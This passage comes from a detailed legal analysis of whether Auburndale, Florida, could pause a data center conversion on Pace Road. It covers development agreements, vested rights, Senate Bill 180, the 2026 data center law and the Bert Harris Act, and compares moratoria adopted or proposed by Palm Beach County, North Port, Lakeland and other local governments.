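An owner who does not want to rely on a court's judgment of fairness can ask the local government for a development agreement. Sections 163.3220 to 163.3243 of the Florida Statutes allow these contracts, which fix the rules for a project for up to 30 years. The agreement must state the permitted uses and the size of the development, and the government must hold at least two public hearings before signing it. The agreement's benefits pass to later owners.

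While the agreement lasts, the laws in force when it was signed govern the project. The city can apply a later law only after a public hearing and only on certain grounds. The law qualifies if it neither conflicts with the agreement nor prevents the agreed uses, if the agreement anticipated it, or if it is essential to public health, safety or welfare and expressly applies to projects under such agreements. The city can also apply a later law if conditions have changed substantially or the developer supplied seriously inaccurate information. A moratorium that simply stopped all data center applications would be hard to justify on any of these grounds.

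Auburndale signed an agreement for this land called a Developer's Agreement. It was with Lincoln's company and dealt with sewer service, according to the city's minutes of September 19, 2023 (City of Auburndale, 2023). Lincoln could not build or discharge into the city's sewers until work on the Pace Road system was complete, unless it built a private wastewater system such as a septic tank. It also had to connect to the city's system within 90 days of receiving notice that service was available.

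This agreement probably does not protect a data center. When a commissioner asked what such agreements would mean for the city if it later refused a rezoning, City Attorney Frederick Murphy replied that a developer's agreement "is not zoning" and that the city had expressly left zoning out of the contract. The commission also approved the agreement as an ordinary agenda item, without opening a public hearing, so it does not appear to be an agreement under the statute. Even a clause freezing the rules in force that day would not have helped the owner, because the commission approved the contract three months before the city planned to vote on the industrial zoning, and the clause would have preserved the earlier rules.

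A separate agreement with Pace Road DC Development would completely change the analysis. No report mentions one, and a secret one is unlikely because the agreement would require two hearings.

### The same project at five stages

A city in Polk County could adopt a one-year freeze on accepting, reviewing and approving data center applications, with no exemptions. If a site's zoning clearly allowed data centers, the owner's chances of going ahead would depend on how far the project had gone before the freeze.

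If the owner has only the zoning to rely on, the city will very likely win. Under the Pasco decision, paying more for land because of its zoning is a business risk. The main exception is a buyer who asked the city before closing, received a clear written answer and bought the land because of it.

The city could probably stop the owner of a finished warehouse shell from converting it to a data center during the moratorium. The owner has a vested right to the building and a strong claim to use it for the purposes on its permits, but the moratorium doesn't restrict those uses. The owner can lease the space to a manufacturer in the meantime, so the money spent on walls and a roof is not lost. The result could change if the approved drawings already included expensive work that only a data center needs. In *Equity Resources v. County of Leon* (1994), an appeals court protected the unbuilt part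 of a development because its owner had already paid for infrastructure for the whole project.

The outcome is least certain when the owner has only filed a site plan for a data center. If the freeze was already pending on the filing date, the city may hold the plan under the Clearwater rule. If the owner filed a complete plan earlier, the owner can argue that the city must review it under the old rules, and a court might agree. But Florida courts have not held that filing alone creates a vested right, and an owner at this stage has usually spent money on design but not on construction. A temporary pause also takes less from the owner than a ban. In *WCI Communities v. City of Coral Springs* (2004), an appeals court rejected a developer's challenge to a temporary stop on applications for multifamily housing. The city perhaps has a slight advantage if it acted in good faith.

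Washington State avoids most of this uncertainty. Under its building code statute, a city must judge a valid and fully complete building permit application by the zoning rules in force when the owner filed it. The owner need not prove spending, reliance or unfairness. The filing date usually decides the matter, which is simple for courts but encourages developers to file before a city can react. If Florida had Washington's rule, the main question about Pace Road would be whether the November plans were a complete permit application.

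Once the city approves the data center's site plan, the owner has a specific government act to rely on. If the owner then orders transformers, signs construction contracts or borrows money before hearing of a freeze, it would probably win an estoppel claim. If the city announces the freeze a week after the approval and the owner has spent almost nothing in between, the approval might not be enough.

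An owner that has a building permit for the data center and has spent heavily under it is almost certainly protected. The city approved a data center in that building, and the owner cannot recover the cost of specialized electrical and cooling work by leasing the space to someone else. The city could win only in unusual circumstances, such as if staff had no power to issue the permit or the application contained false information.

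The Pace Road project has clearly passed the stage of a finished shell, and the November filing probably puts it at the next stage. The plans were for converting the interiors, so they could be building permit drawings rather than a site plan. No outlet has reported that the city approved them. The owner could argue that the project is further along because the commission approved a binding site plan with the zoning in 2023, but that argument depends on whether the plan included a data center. The purchase price is unknown, as is any amount the owner has paid for engineering, equipment or a power connection. Based on the public facts, the city could probably have included the project in a one-year pause and defended the decision, though with a real chance of losing.

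### Was the exemption required?

Critics can fairly say that the moratorium would stop almost nothing if they have evidence that the exempt Hillwood project is the only data center being prepared in Auburndale. The CommercialCafe listing raises some doubt about that, since a 140-acre campus would take in more land than the Hillwood site. The moratorium could then block development on the other land, unless the exemption covers that land too. The critics' legal case is stronger if the signed ordinance names no data center, if the city sent the buyer no letter before the sale, and if staff were working on the moratorium before the plans arrived.

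The reply is that the city cannot lawfully stop the project, or could do so only by risking an expensive lawsuit. These are separate claims that require different evidence. To show that the city had no choice, its lawyers would need an approval for the data center itself or a written assurance to the buyer, followed by heavy spending. The reported reason, that existing zoning allows the use, is not enough, because zoning alone is about the weakest ground for a vested right under Florida law. Staff may have better, undisclosed grounds, or reporters may have shortened a longer explanation.

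Showing that a suit would be risky for the city takes much less. An owner with two finished buildings, a plausible reading of the zoning and plans already on file has enough to bring one. It could seek an order making the city process its plans. It could also use the Bert Harris Act, which can require compensation for an inordinate burden on an owner, or Senate Bill 180, a 2025 law against stricter local rules after hurricanes. Auburndale expected about $9 million in property tax revenue for fiscal year 2024, according to the September 2023 minutes. A long case against a developer of Hillwood's size would be a serious expense even if the city won.

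That budget figure also suggests a less defensive motive. The $1 billion promised from the project over 15 years averages about $67 million a year, more than seven times the city's annual property tax revenue at the time. The estimate may be far too high, but commissioners could want the money and find it easier to say that the law left them no choice. There is no public evidence that anyone in Auburndale did this.

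A similar argument arose during the 2023 rezoning. Stephanie Madden, a Lakeland commissioner who opposed the industrial plan, told Auburndale's commissioners that developers had threatened Lakeland with lawsuits over its votes too, and urged them not to feel legally bound. George Lindsey, a county commissioner, was more cautious. "There's a fine line between what you prefer and what you can impose," Lindsey told LkldNow. Madden's legal argument was stronger at the time, because Lincoln was asking for zoning it did not yet have. The planning commission had also voted 3–2 against the request, so approval needed four of the five commissioners. Auburndale could have refused the request or written a narrower list of uses. By 2026 it had given up much of that freedom, though probably not all.

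Even without the exemption for this project, the moratorium could not lawfully take away a vested right, although the owner might have to sue to prove it had one. The exemption therefore matters most if the owner has no vested right, because it then gives the owner something the law did not require. Florida governments have made that choice before. DeSoto County's moratorium spares rezoning applications for a disputed project, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto approves data center moratorium, but controversial project can advance* (2026). An owner who still needs a rezoning cannot claim that existing zoning protects the project. North Port instead withheld final approval from a pending application, as Sarasota Magazine reported.

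Auburndale's commissioners could replace the automatic exemption with one for any owner who proves a vested right. Pace Road DC Development would then have to produce its letters, approvals and receipts, and the city would have to explain in writing why it accepted or rejected them. The owner might still sue, but a decision based on that record would be much easier to defend than one based on a sentence about existing zoning.

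## State laws that limit, permit or put a price on a local pause

An owner who proves a vested right wins permission to finish one project. Under Senate Bill 180, a 2025 state law, that owner or a resident with no project could ask a judge to void the whole moratorium. Auburndale could base part of its defense on a 2026 state law on data centers. The Bert Harris Act, an older property rights law, is probably the main reason the moratorium lasts one year.

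### Senate Bill 180

Florida's legislature passed Senate Bill 180 as a hurricane recovery measure, and Governor Ron DeSantis approved it on June 26, 2025. Two sections of the law, *Ch. 2025-190* (2025) in the Laws of Florida, restrict local land use rules.

| | Section 18 | Section 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Counties in a federal disaster declaration and within 100 miles of a hurricane's track, plus their cities | Counties in the federal declarations for Hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton, plus their cities |
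| When it applies | For one year after a hurricane makes landfall | From August 1, 2024, until October 1, 2027 |
| Moratoria it forbids | On construction or redevelopment of any property | On construction or redevelopment of property that those three hurricanes damaged |
| Other measures it forbids | More restrictive or burdensome plans, land development regulations and permit procedures | The same |
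| Who may sue | Any person | A resident of the county or city, or the owner of a business there |

Section 18 applies only after a new storm, but Section 28 already binds Auburndale because Polk County was in the Hurricane Milton declaration. Section 28 covers virtually every county in the state, according to *Florida 2026 Legislative Session*, a law firm's summary by Arza, Gassant and colleagues (2026). In *How Florida Ties Localities' Hands on Everything* (Reed, 2026), a Polk County commissioner recalls that Milton's floodwater took three weeks to recede from some neighborhoods.

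Both sections forbid a local government to "propose or adopt" the listed measures, so a challenger does not have to wait for the final vote. A measure that violates section 28 is void from the start.

A resident or business owner who files a complaint showing a violation of section 28 is entitled to a preliminary injunction, which stops the city from carrying out the measure while the case continues. This strongly favors challengers, because plaintiffs normally must also show other things, including harm that money could not repair. An early injunction against a one-year moratorium could effectively decide the case, because the year might end before the judge reached a final decision.

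A successful plaintiff also recovers attorney fees and costs. The city can avoid paying them by withdrawing a proposed moratorium within 14 days of a written warning. If it has already adopted the moratorium, it must announce a repeal within 14 days and finish the repeal within another 14, which is tight for an ordinance that needs two readings and ten days' notice. Section 28 does not clearly authorize damages, and mentions them only where it bars a court from awarding them.

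Under an exception that could matter on Pace Road, a city may enforce a stricter rule or permit condition if the landowner applied for the change on its own property. If the owner has to amend its planned development to add a generator yard, the city could attach noise conditions to that amendment with much less risk than if it imposed them by ordinance.

Legislators tried to narrow the law in 2026 with SB 840. The bill would have ended the statewide freeze in July 2026 and limited future restrictions to hurricane rebuilding, according to a commentary in The Invading Sea (2026). It passed the Senate 38–0 on February 19 but died in a House subcommittee on March 13 (Florida Senate, *SB 840*, 2026), so Section 28 remains as the legislature wrote it in 2025.

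The courts have also left the law in place. In December 2025 Judge Angela Dempsey refused to block it but let a challenge by 25 cities and counties go forward, WUSF reported. Dempsey later dismissed most of the claims, though accounts of that ruling differ. Arza and colleagues date it to February 2026 and list one surviving claim, that the law imposes costs on local governments without paying for them. Hoodline's *Tallahassee Judge Guts Challenge to Florida Growth Law, but Fight Rages On* (2026), an AI-assisted article, dates a written order to March 31. It lists two more surviving claims, by an Orange County resident who argues that the law is arbitrary and too vague. The vagueness claim has some force, since neither section defines "more restrictive or burdensome".

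### Whether section 28 forbids a data center moratorium

Auburndale's best defense is that section 28 forbids moratoria on hurricane-damaged property, while section 18 forbids them on any property. The legislature evidently knew how to write the broader ban and did not use it in section 28. If every moratorium also counted as a "more restrictive" procedure, the words about hurricane damage would have no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless. The Pace Road buildings were standing or under construction when Milton crossed Florida in October 2024, but there is no report that the storm damaged them.

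A challenger would reply that refusing to accept applications is about as restrictive as a permit procedure can be. Auburndale would probably follow the adoption procedure for zoning rules to avoid the mistake that invalidated Sanibel's building moratorium. That would help the challenger, because the city would then have trouble denying that the moratorium is a land development regulation.

At least one trial judge has read the law broadly. In August 2026 Judge Sandra Upchurch ruled that Palm Coast had broken it by raising impact fees, which developers pay toward roads, parks and fire service. 93.1 Coast Country's *Judge Rules Against Palm Coast's 2025 Impact Fee Increases* (2026) reports that Upchurch treated the fees as land development regulations. The ruling does not bind judges in Polk County, and Palm Coast was considering an appeal. Still, a freeze on permits looks more like a land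 development regulation than a fee does.

Developers have also used the law against an ordinary moratorium. Deltona, a city northeast of Orlando, approved a nine-month pause on residential development on June 30, 2025, four days after the governor signed the bill. According to 1000 Friends of Florida's *Local Impacts of SB 180*, developers responded with the notice that precedes a lawsuit. The group campaigns for growth management and is suing over the law.

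The standards that Auburndale wants to write are at greater legal risk than the pause. A new sound limit or a larger buffer would clearly be more restrictive on a site where the zoning already allows a data center. Lakeland is in a better position if its attorney is right that the city's code already prohibits data centers, because rules allowing them under strict conditions would then loosen the code. Auburndale cannot make that argument about Pace Road because it has accepted that the existing zoning permits a data center there.

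### The 2026 data center law

Local governments have looked to Senate Bill 484 for a way around this problem. The House passed the bill 92–16, and the Senate gave final approval on March 13, 2026, by 31–6 (Florida Senate, *CS/CS/SB 484*, 2026). DeSantis signed it in Lakeland on May 7, and it became chapter 2026-65. Most of it took effect on July 1, but the section on local authority took effect when the bill became law.

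In that section, 163.326 of the Florida Statutes, the final text of Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026) provides that local governments "shall maintain the authority" that is "granted by law" to make plans and development rules for large load customers. A large load customer is one whose expected monthly peak, measured as the highest average over 15 minutes, is at least 50 megawatts at a single location. The first phase on Pace Road would have seven times that load. Tenants who share a location count together, so the owner could not get below the threshold by leasing the two warehouses to separate companies.

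The section also prevents a large load customer from qualifying as an "electric substation" under a different statute, which streamlines local approval for substations. Without that sentence, a developer might have argued that a data center with its own high-voltage equipment should get the same streamlined approval.

The law required utilities whose rates the state regulates to file new electricity tariffs by October 1, 2026. Each large load customer must pay the full cost of serving it, including new lines and generation, so that other customers do not subsidize it. The tariffs may require a data center to pay for capacity it reserved but never used. They must also include safeguards against selling power to large customers controlled by certain foreign countries.

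The law sets no minimum distance between a data center and its neighbors. A House version would have banned construction permits for new data centers within five miles of any home or school, measured from the edge of the parcel, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/HB 1007*. In a small city, that would have excluded almost every site, surely including Pace Road. The final law instead requires an independent study, due July 1, 2027, with recommendations on siting. Carlton Fields' *Florida Senate Bill 484 Revisions to Regulations of Large Scale Data Centers* notes that unfavorable findings could lead to further state limits.

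The law has no exemption for data centers in older buildings. For water permits and public records, it defines a data center to include a facility that is inside a larger structure and uses environmental control equipment to keep its machines in working condition. The electricity rules depend on the size of the load and do not mention the building. The law therefore covers a conversion on Pace Road once its expected load reaches 50 megawatts. But it does not require a city to pause such a project, and it does not cancel a vested right to build one.

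### Twelve months of confidentiality

A company planning a data center can ask a local economic development agency to keep its plans secret for up to 12 months. It must ask in writing before signing an incentive agreement. The final text of the 2026 law, Senate Bill 484, shows that the statute already allowed the 12 months, although Suncoast Searchlight attributed the option to the new law. Other businesses can obtain a second 12 months while they are still considering a move, but Senate Bill 484 removed that extension for data centers.

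An earlier version would have barred agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about possible data centers. The House deleted that ban, according to the Florida Senate's *House Message Summary* (2026).

Even a year of confidentiality can affect whether a moratorium comes in time, because a developer can use it to study a site, arrange power and buy land before residents know that anyone is interested. Staff who know about the plan may be unable to explain publicly why the city needs new rules. There is no report that anyone requested confidentiality for Pace Road. If the buyer had requested it when it bought the land in December 2025, the protection could have lasted until December 2026, unless the information came out some other way first.

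### Whether the data center law overrides Senate Bill 180

The final text of Senate Bill 484 does not mention Senate Bill 180. It also contains no phrase such as "notwithstanding any other law", which legislators commonly use when they want a new statute to prevail over an old one. The dispute is over what the Legislature meant by not specifying which law prevails.

Local governments can point to a finding in the law that the legislature "intends" data centers' effects to be handled through local plans and land development regulations. The legislature made that section effective in May 2026, about 17 months before the freeze was due to end. That timing would be odd if nearly every county had to wait until October 2027 to write a new rule. Courts also tend to prefer the later and more specific statute when two conflict, and the 2026 law is both.

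Madison County's draft uses this argument. Its findings quote the legislature's statement about data centers at length, and the next page quotes the sentence preserving local authority, as WWALS shows. If a challenger invoked the 2025 law, the county could say that the legislature had singled out data centers for local regulation.

Developers also have a good reply based on the wording. To "maintain" authority is to keep what one has, and authority "granted by law" is arguably whatever remains after Senate Bill 180. The two statutes can operate together, because a city can still refuse a rezoning and enforce its existing code during the freeze. Florida courts are reluctant to find that one statute repealed part of another by implication. The narrowing bill also died the day the Senate took its final vote on Senate Bill 484, though this is weak evidence of what Senate Bill 484 means because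 bills fail for many reasons.

1000 Friends of Florida reports that Brevard County lost plan amendments protecting its barrier island and the Indian River Lagoon because of Senate Bill 180, even though the legislature had required those protections. Cities that rely on the 2026 law have reason to worry, because its general statement about local authority may protect their rules no better than that direct order protected Brevard's.

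Florida Public Power's *Governor Ron DeSantis Signs Law to Protect Floridians from Subsidizing Data Centers* quotes DeSantis as saying the law "ensures that local governments maintain the authority to reject data center development". They have that authority over a project that needs a rezoning, whichever side is right about the freeze. After the signing, leaders in Pinellas County were waiting for legal opinions on whether the law overrides parts of Senate Bill 180, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis signs bill regulating costs, water use tied to large-scale data centers*.

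No appeals court seems to have ruled on this question. A temporary pause on data centers of 50 megawatts or more has a reasonable chance of surviving because the city can rely on both the 2026 law and the hurricane-damage wording. For smaller data centers, it would have to rely mainly on the hurricane-damage wording. Auburndale could reduce its risk by adopting the state's 50-megawatt threshold, but the pause would then not cover smaller projects.

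### The Bert Harris Act

Senate Bill 180 voids certain local rules. The Bert Harris Act, section 70.001 of the Florida Statutes, has instead let owners seek compensation or other relief since 1995 from a government whose action inordinately burdens their land, even if the action is otherwise lawful.

A government imposes an inordinate burden if it directly restricts the use of land so that the owner is permanently unable to attain a reasonable, investment-backed expectation for an existing use or a vested right. It also does so if it leaves the owner permanently bearing an unfair share of a burden that the public should carry.

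An "existing use" includes the current use of the land and any reasonably foreseeable, nonspeculative use that suits the land, is compatible with its neighbors and has already raised its market value. The owner on Pace Road might therefore have a claim for money even if it lost an argument about vested rights. It would need to show that buyers were already paying more for the site because it could hold a data center. The price it paid in December 2025 and a marketing brochure from before the sale could both be strong evidence of that.

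In *Ocean Concrete v. Indian River County* (2018), a state appeals court held that a trial judge had been wrong to reject a company's Harris Act claim. The company had bought industrial land where the zoning allowed a concrete plant and had applied for site plan approval. After neighbors objected, the county removed concrete plants from the district's permitted uses. The sequence resembles the one in Auburndale, except that Indian River County banned the use permanently and its code had explicitly listed concrete plants as a permitted use.

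At least 90 days before suing, an owner must send the government a written claim with an appraisal showing the loss in value. The government notifies the adjoining owners and must make a written settlement offer within those 90 days. The offer can be money, a permit, different conditions on the project or a refusal to change anything. If the owner rejects the offer and sues, a judge decides whether the burden is inordinate. A jury then normally sets the compensation, based on the fall in market value. Either side may have to pay the other's attorney fees, depending largely on whether the settlement offer was genuine. Only the landowner can bring the claim, so residents cannot use the act to challenge the exemption.

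### Temporary restrictions and the one-year mark

The Harris Act generally excludes temporary impacts. In 2011 the legislature added that a temporary impact on development lasting longer than one year may be an inordinate burden, "depending upon the circumstances". A moratorium of exactly one year therefore falls within the exclusion. A longer one would let owners argue for compensation, though the government would not automatically have to pay.

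The relevant period is how long the restriction affects the land, which may be longer than the ordinance's term. Alder, the developer in the hypothetical schedule, applied on January 20, 2027. If the city stopped processing applications when it announced the draft on February 1, and the moratorium ran from March 15, 2027, to March 15, 2028, Alder's application would have been on hold for 408 days. A careful attorney would either start the one-year period on the date of the first hold or let earlier applications proceed.

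An extension causes the same problem, and so does a longer initial pause, such as the 18 months that North Port considered (Kuizon, 2026, *North Port considers 18-month moratorium on data centers*). An owner has only a year to present a claim after the government first applies a rule to its land, so a long pause gives the owner a reason to act early.

The longer-than-one-year rule may not apply to a warehouse conversion. It covers "development" as section 380.04 defines it, and that definition excludes alterations that affect only a building's interior. The plans that Pace Road DC Development submitted in November were for interiors, so the city could argue that pausing such work does not pause development. That argument would be much weaker if the project needs outdoor generators and cooling equipment, or if a judge treats the switch to a data center as a material change in use.

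Federal law gives governments more room to delay development. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when a government takes private property, and a regulation can amount to a taking if it goes too far. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners challenged two moratoria that had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for a total of 32 months. They argued that even a temporary ban on all use was automatically a taking. The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3, and held that judges should weigh the circumstances of each case, including the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

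The Court said that a moratorium longer than a year may deserve "special skepticism", but it did not set a one-year limit, since it declined to find an automatic taking after 32 months. In *Leon County v. Gluesenkamp* (2004), a Florida appeals court relied on that decision to reject a claim by landowners who temporarily could not get a building permit. A federal claim over a 12-month pause on Pace Road would be weak because the owner could still lease out the buildings.

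### The choice of one year

City attorneys can cite both the Harris Act and *Tahoe-Sierra* when they recommend 12 months. The timing of Senate Bill 180 is another reason for that length. If Auburndale adopted its moratorium in January 2027, the pause would end in January 2028, about three months after the state's freeze on stricter rules expires. Staff could study the subject during 2027, receive the state's siting report in July and begin formally adopting new standards in October. The two hearings would fit into the remaining time if nothing went wrong. A six-month pause would end before the city could safely adopt the new standards.

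A hurricane could delay this plan. If one passed within 100 miles of Polk County during the 2027 season and the disaster declaration included the county, section 18 would bar the city from adopting stricter standards for a year after landfall, or a new moratorium in the meantime. The existing pause might remain in effect, because the section forbids proposing or adopting a moratorium but does not expressly forbid continuing one.

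None of this required Auburndale to exempt the Hillwood project. A 12-month pause that included Pace Road would probably create no liability under the Harris Act, and a federal claim would be unlikely to succeed. DeSoto County's attorney also recommended a one-year pause that excluded pending applications, but Suncoast Searchlight did not report a legal reason for the length or the exclusion. The two precautions partly overlap, since a short pause already removes much of the financial risk of including a pending project.

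Senate Bill 180 gives the city a stronger practical reason to exempt the project. If Pace Road DC Development sued under the law and won an early injunction, Auburndale could lose its moratorium against every other data center. The exemption removes the company's motive to sue, and the company is the party best able to pay for such a case. The exemption does not make the moratorium more lawful, and another landowner or a resident who favors data centers could still sue.

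The city may also be giving up a chance to negotiate conditions with the owner. A Harris Act settlement can let a project proceed on conditions that protect the public, such as quieter generators or a cap on water use. Even without a formal claim, the owner might accept similar terms in return for an exemption. Senate Bill 180's exception for changes that an owner requests would be a fairly safe way to make those terms binding. The reported draft exempts the project because of its zoning, with no mention of anything the owner must do in return.

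## How other moratoria treated projects already under way

Palm Beach County also let its most disputed data center project continue during a moratorium, but county staff attached conditions to the approval. Other local governments have tried to pause such projects, and a few have no moratorium. The table shows what happened to the project that started each dispute.

| Place | Pause | Stage of the project | What happened to the project |
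|---|---|---|---|
| Palm Beach County | Hold on new applications, July 7, 2026 (5–2); one-year moratorium, September 24 (unanimous) | Smaller version approved in 2016; expansion requests under review | Outside the pause. Commissioners refused a large expansion; staff approved a smaller one |
| North Port | 18 months, under discussion in summer 2026 | Site plan filed July 20, 2026 | Staff may review it, but without final approval; application incomplete at last report |
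| Lakeland | 12 months; all four commissioners present asked for a draft on June 12, 2026 | Concept review | Developer canceled the review meeting; application still active in June |
| Pinellas Park | One year, proposed in 2026 | Plans announced | Inside the proposed pause; outcome unclear |
| Citrus County | One year, approved by early June 2026 (unanimous) | Needs a rezoning | Rezoning blocked for the year |
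| DeSoto County | Approved in 2026; attorney advised one year | Needs a rezoning | Exempt |
| Indiantown | None; 4–1 vote against, reported September 2, 2026 | Unclear | Existing rules still apply |
| Hill County, Texas | Rescinded after a lawsuit, reported June 4, 2026 | Unclear | No pause in force |
| Fort Meade | None | Zoning change and tax break granted in 2025 | Backed by the city; more approvals needed |
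| Fairfax County, Virginia | None; stricter permanent rules from September 2024 | Site plans already filed | Old rules apply |

### Project Tango's two routes to approval

Project Tango is the code name for a data center campus on 202 acres along Southern Boulevard in western Palm Beach County. Arden, a community of 2,300 homes, borders the site, and an elementary school is nearby. Brutus (2026) reported in *'Not compatible'* that a 2016 approval already allowed a 206,000-square-foot data center there, next to warehouses with almost six times that floor area. PBA Holdings, the longtime landowner, wanted nearly 3.6 million square feet in total, including an AI data center of about 1 million square feet with a projected load of 600 megawatts.

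The owner filed the request in October 2025, according to Palm Beach County's *Project Tango* page, but it drew little notice until December. Stet News' *County denial could bolster behind-scenes case against AI data center* (2026) describes how residents of Arden discovered an attempt to win two rezoning approvals in less than a week and forced a postponement.

Palm Beach County commissioners paused new data center applications on July 7, 2026, but WPTV's *Palm Beach County passes AI data center moratorium* reported that the pause did not cover Project Tango. The county still had to process proposals that owners had submitted before that date. The residents whose emails had prompted the pause therefore had to fight the project at a hearing on July 15.

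That hearing lasted about 12 hours and ended in a 5–1 vote against the expansion. It was quasi-judicial, meaning commissioners act somewhat like judges and must decide on the evidence before them. Mayor Sara Baxter recused herself because she had publicly opposed the project. If the owner of the Pace Road site ever has to ask the Auburndale commission to amend the site plan, a commissioner who had already promised to vote no might also have to sit out.

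The developer's figures also came under scrutiny at the hearing. Santiago Lattanzio, who reviewed the noise study independently, found that its model included only five fans and five chillers, although the site would need roughly 180 cooling modules. The project's manager, Ernie Cox, told WPTV that the cooling system would use about 5,000 gallons of water a day, while Brutus reported a developers' figure of 100,000. The two numbers may describe different versions of the plan. The estimate for the Auburndale project is close to Cox's, at 4,665 gallons a day, and residents there may never get a hearing at which to question it.

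The refusal covered only the additional floor area. Construction continued under the 2016 approvals, and the owner could revise and resubmit the application, according to WPTV's *Palm Beach County denies Project Tango expansion*. Staff could also change the mix of uses within the approved master plan's 2.02 million square feet without going to the commission or taking public testimony. Stet News estimated that the site's two owners could each convert about 1 million square feet to data center space. The total would be roughly twice what commissioners had just refused.

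PBA Holdings took this second route. On September 24, Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously gave final approval to a one-year moratorium on large data centers, according to Dorsainvil (2026) in *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*. Thirteen days later, on October 7, staff approved an increase in data center space from 200,000 to nearly 700,000 square feet, as Engelhardt (2026) reported in *Project Tango grows*.

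Palm Beach County's *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026) describes a moratorium that covers new applications and any pending ones that staff have not yet found "sufficient", meaning complete enough to review. Applications past that point continue under the old rules, but the county may attach conditions to reduce substantial risks to public health, safety or welfare.

The draft clauses in the same report don't contain that exception. They bar the county from accepting, processing or approving any application for a large-scale data center. The ordinance's title mentions a savings clause, which may contain the exception. Auburndale would be wise to put its exemption in the main text of its moratorium, so that readers don't have to infer it from a staff memo.

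### The threat of a lawsuit

On September 28, nine days before the approval, PBA Holdings' attorney, Ethan Loeb, warned the county in a letter that it was exposing itself to "significant and potentially catastrophic financial liability" (Engelhardt, 2026, *Project Tango lawyer threatened county*). Loeb objected to staff requests for noise, vibration and heat studies, for the center's megawatt capacity and for an 850-foot setback, arguing that the zoning code required none of them. He also wrote that the zoning director, Wendy Hernandez, was creating personal liability for herself.

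Hoffman (2026), in *Project Tango attorney threatened legal action*, also reported the warning and the approval that followed it. The evidence is mixed on whether the threat worked. In July, staff had recommended approving the larger project if the owner accepted more than a dozen conditions. In October, Hernandez again imposed many conditions, including some that PBA Holdings found unacceptable. The dispute was still open in late November, with a new public hearing approaching.

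Auburndale's staff may hear the same objection if they ask the Pace Road owner for a noise study before the city writes its new standards.

### The other owner's warehouses

Another proposal on the same Palm Beach County site resembles the Auburndale project even more closely. WPB Logistics bought 60 acres there in 2023 for $36 million, with the right to build 1.2 million square feet of warehouses. It now wants to build data centers instead, and has asked county staff to approve the change because the county's code treats both uses as light industrial. Both WPB Logistics and the Pace Road owner want to build something that needs far more power on land the public had understood to be a business park, and neither expects a vote on the use.

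Tatiana Yaques, a retired land use attorney, argued against such conversions before the commissioners. Yaques said the comprehensive plan controls what staff may approve, however the code defines a data center. Under this argument, staff cannot approve a hyperscale center if it is really heavy industry and the plan allows only light industry. The county's Zoning Commission had used similar reasoning when it voted 6–0 on July 2 to recommend denial.

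The size of the electrical load best supports this argument. Gary Brown, a planning commissioner, said that 600 megawatts was roughly twice the demand of a primary aluminum smelter (Brutus, 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners put a halt on massive artificial intelligence data centers*). The Auburndale Technology Center might reach 700 megawatts. Residents there could make the same argument if Auburndale's comprehensive plan limits the site to light industry. The 2023 list of uses suggests such a limit, since the only manufacturing it includes is light manufacturing.

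However, Hernandez told commissioners that staff would consider their view of the plan when reviewing the conversions, and staff still approved PBA Holdings' request less than three months later. This weakens the argument, because a commission's opinion about the plan evidently does not bind staff, at least when the commission gives that opinion while deciding a different application.

### Applications caught in review

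North Port has been stricter with a data center application. The city received a site plan for a data center and offices on the evening of July 20, 2026, according to the City of North Port's *Data Center Application Info* page, and the commission discussed data centers at its regular meeting the next day. The applicant, North Port 300, may have filed then to get ahead of a pause, or its drawings may just have been ready.

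North Port 300's plan covers 896,000 square feet of buildings, including about 123,200 square feet of offices. The city has designated the area as an employment center since 2002, with zoning for light and heavy industry, warehouses, shops and homes. Like the Pace Road owner, North Port 300 can therefore argue that its city invited intensive development long before anyone objected to data centers.

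North Port's approach, as described by Sarasota Magazine, lets staff continue their review but withholds final approval. This keeps the applicant from losing a year or more of review time without letting the city approve a building before it has written the rules. The applicant may still lose its financing or its tenant while it waits. Staff have found the application insufficient and are waiting for a response, so missing information is currently delaying it as much as any pause.

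Palm Beach County's rule would not have exempted North Port 300, because the project's application was not yet sufficient. A cutoff based only on the filing date would have exempted it if the city had chosen July 21. Under an exemption like the one reported in Auburndale, the result would depend on the site's zoning.

In Lakeland, the developer of Project Swan had asked only for concept review of its plan for 60.5 acres of undeveloped land, and had canceled the review meeting by early June. LkldNow (2026) reported that on June 12, the four commissioners present, of seven, all supported drafting a 12-month moratorium. The developer canceled before the commission requested the moratorium, so the moratorium was not the reason, although opposition was already growing.

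Lakeland's city attorney, Palmer Davis, wanted to limit the pause to very large users of electricity. Davis said a general ban on data centers could have odd results, because City Hall probably has a data center for its own computers. Davis suggested using the state's 50-megawatt threshold and, in fairness to data centers, covering every customer of that size. Lakeland had no customer that large at the time. Under that wording, Project Swan's electrical load, not its floor area, would decide whether the pause applied to it. On June 11, WUSF described the project as still active while the developer considered its options. Its status since then is unclear, though the city was still planning its study of data centers in early December.

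Pinellas Park proposed the broadest restrictions on pending projects. Its draft one-year moratorium on new and expanded data centers would include projects already in the pipeline, according to Tampa Bay Business & Wealth's *Pinellas Park proposes one-year moratorium on new data centers*. The city drafted the moratorium weeks after American Tower announced a 4-megawatt "edge" data center, a small facility close to its users. It is unclear whether the city adopted it.

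At 4 megawatts, the American Tower project would be too small for Palm Beach County's moratorium, which starts at 50. According to a survey of other pauses by Palm Beach County staff, Bay County's starts at 5 megawatts and Pasco County's at 2.5, so the project would be just below Bay County's threshold but covered by Pasco County's pause. The 2026 state law on large electricity customers also starts at 50 megawatts, so it helps Pinellas Park less than the city's timing might suggest.

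### Two counties with a rezoning still to decide

Citrus and DeSoto counties each faced a large project that still needed a rezoning, and they treated the owners in opposite ways.

Citrus County's commissioners unanimously approved a one-year freeze on rezonings that could lead to data centers, according to FOX 13's *Citrus County Commission unanimously approves yearlong freeze*. Residents had packed the chamber over the Deltona Corporation's 800-acre site at Holder. WUSF reported that the county approved the freeze in the week before June 11, 2026. FOX 13 may have been covering an earlier vote in the same process, because it described the state's data center bill as passed but didn't mention that the governor had signed it in May.

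The freeze affects the Holder site because the owner cannot build a data center there without new zoning. It may not affect land elsewhere in the county where existing zoning already allows one, just as it would not affect Pace Road.

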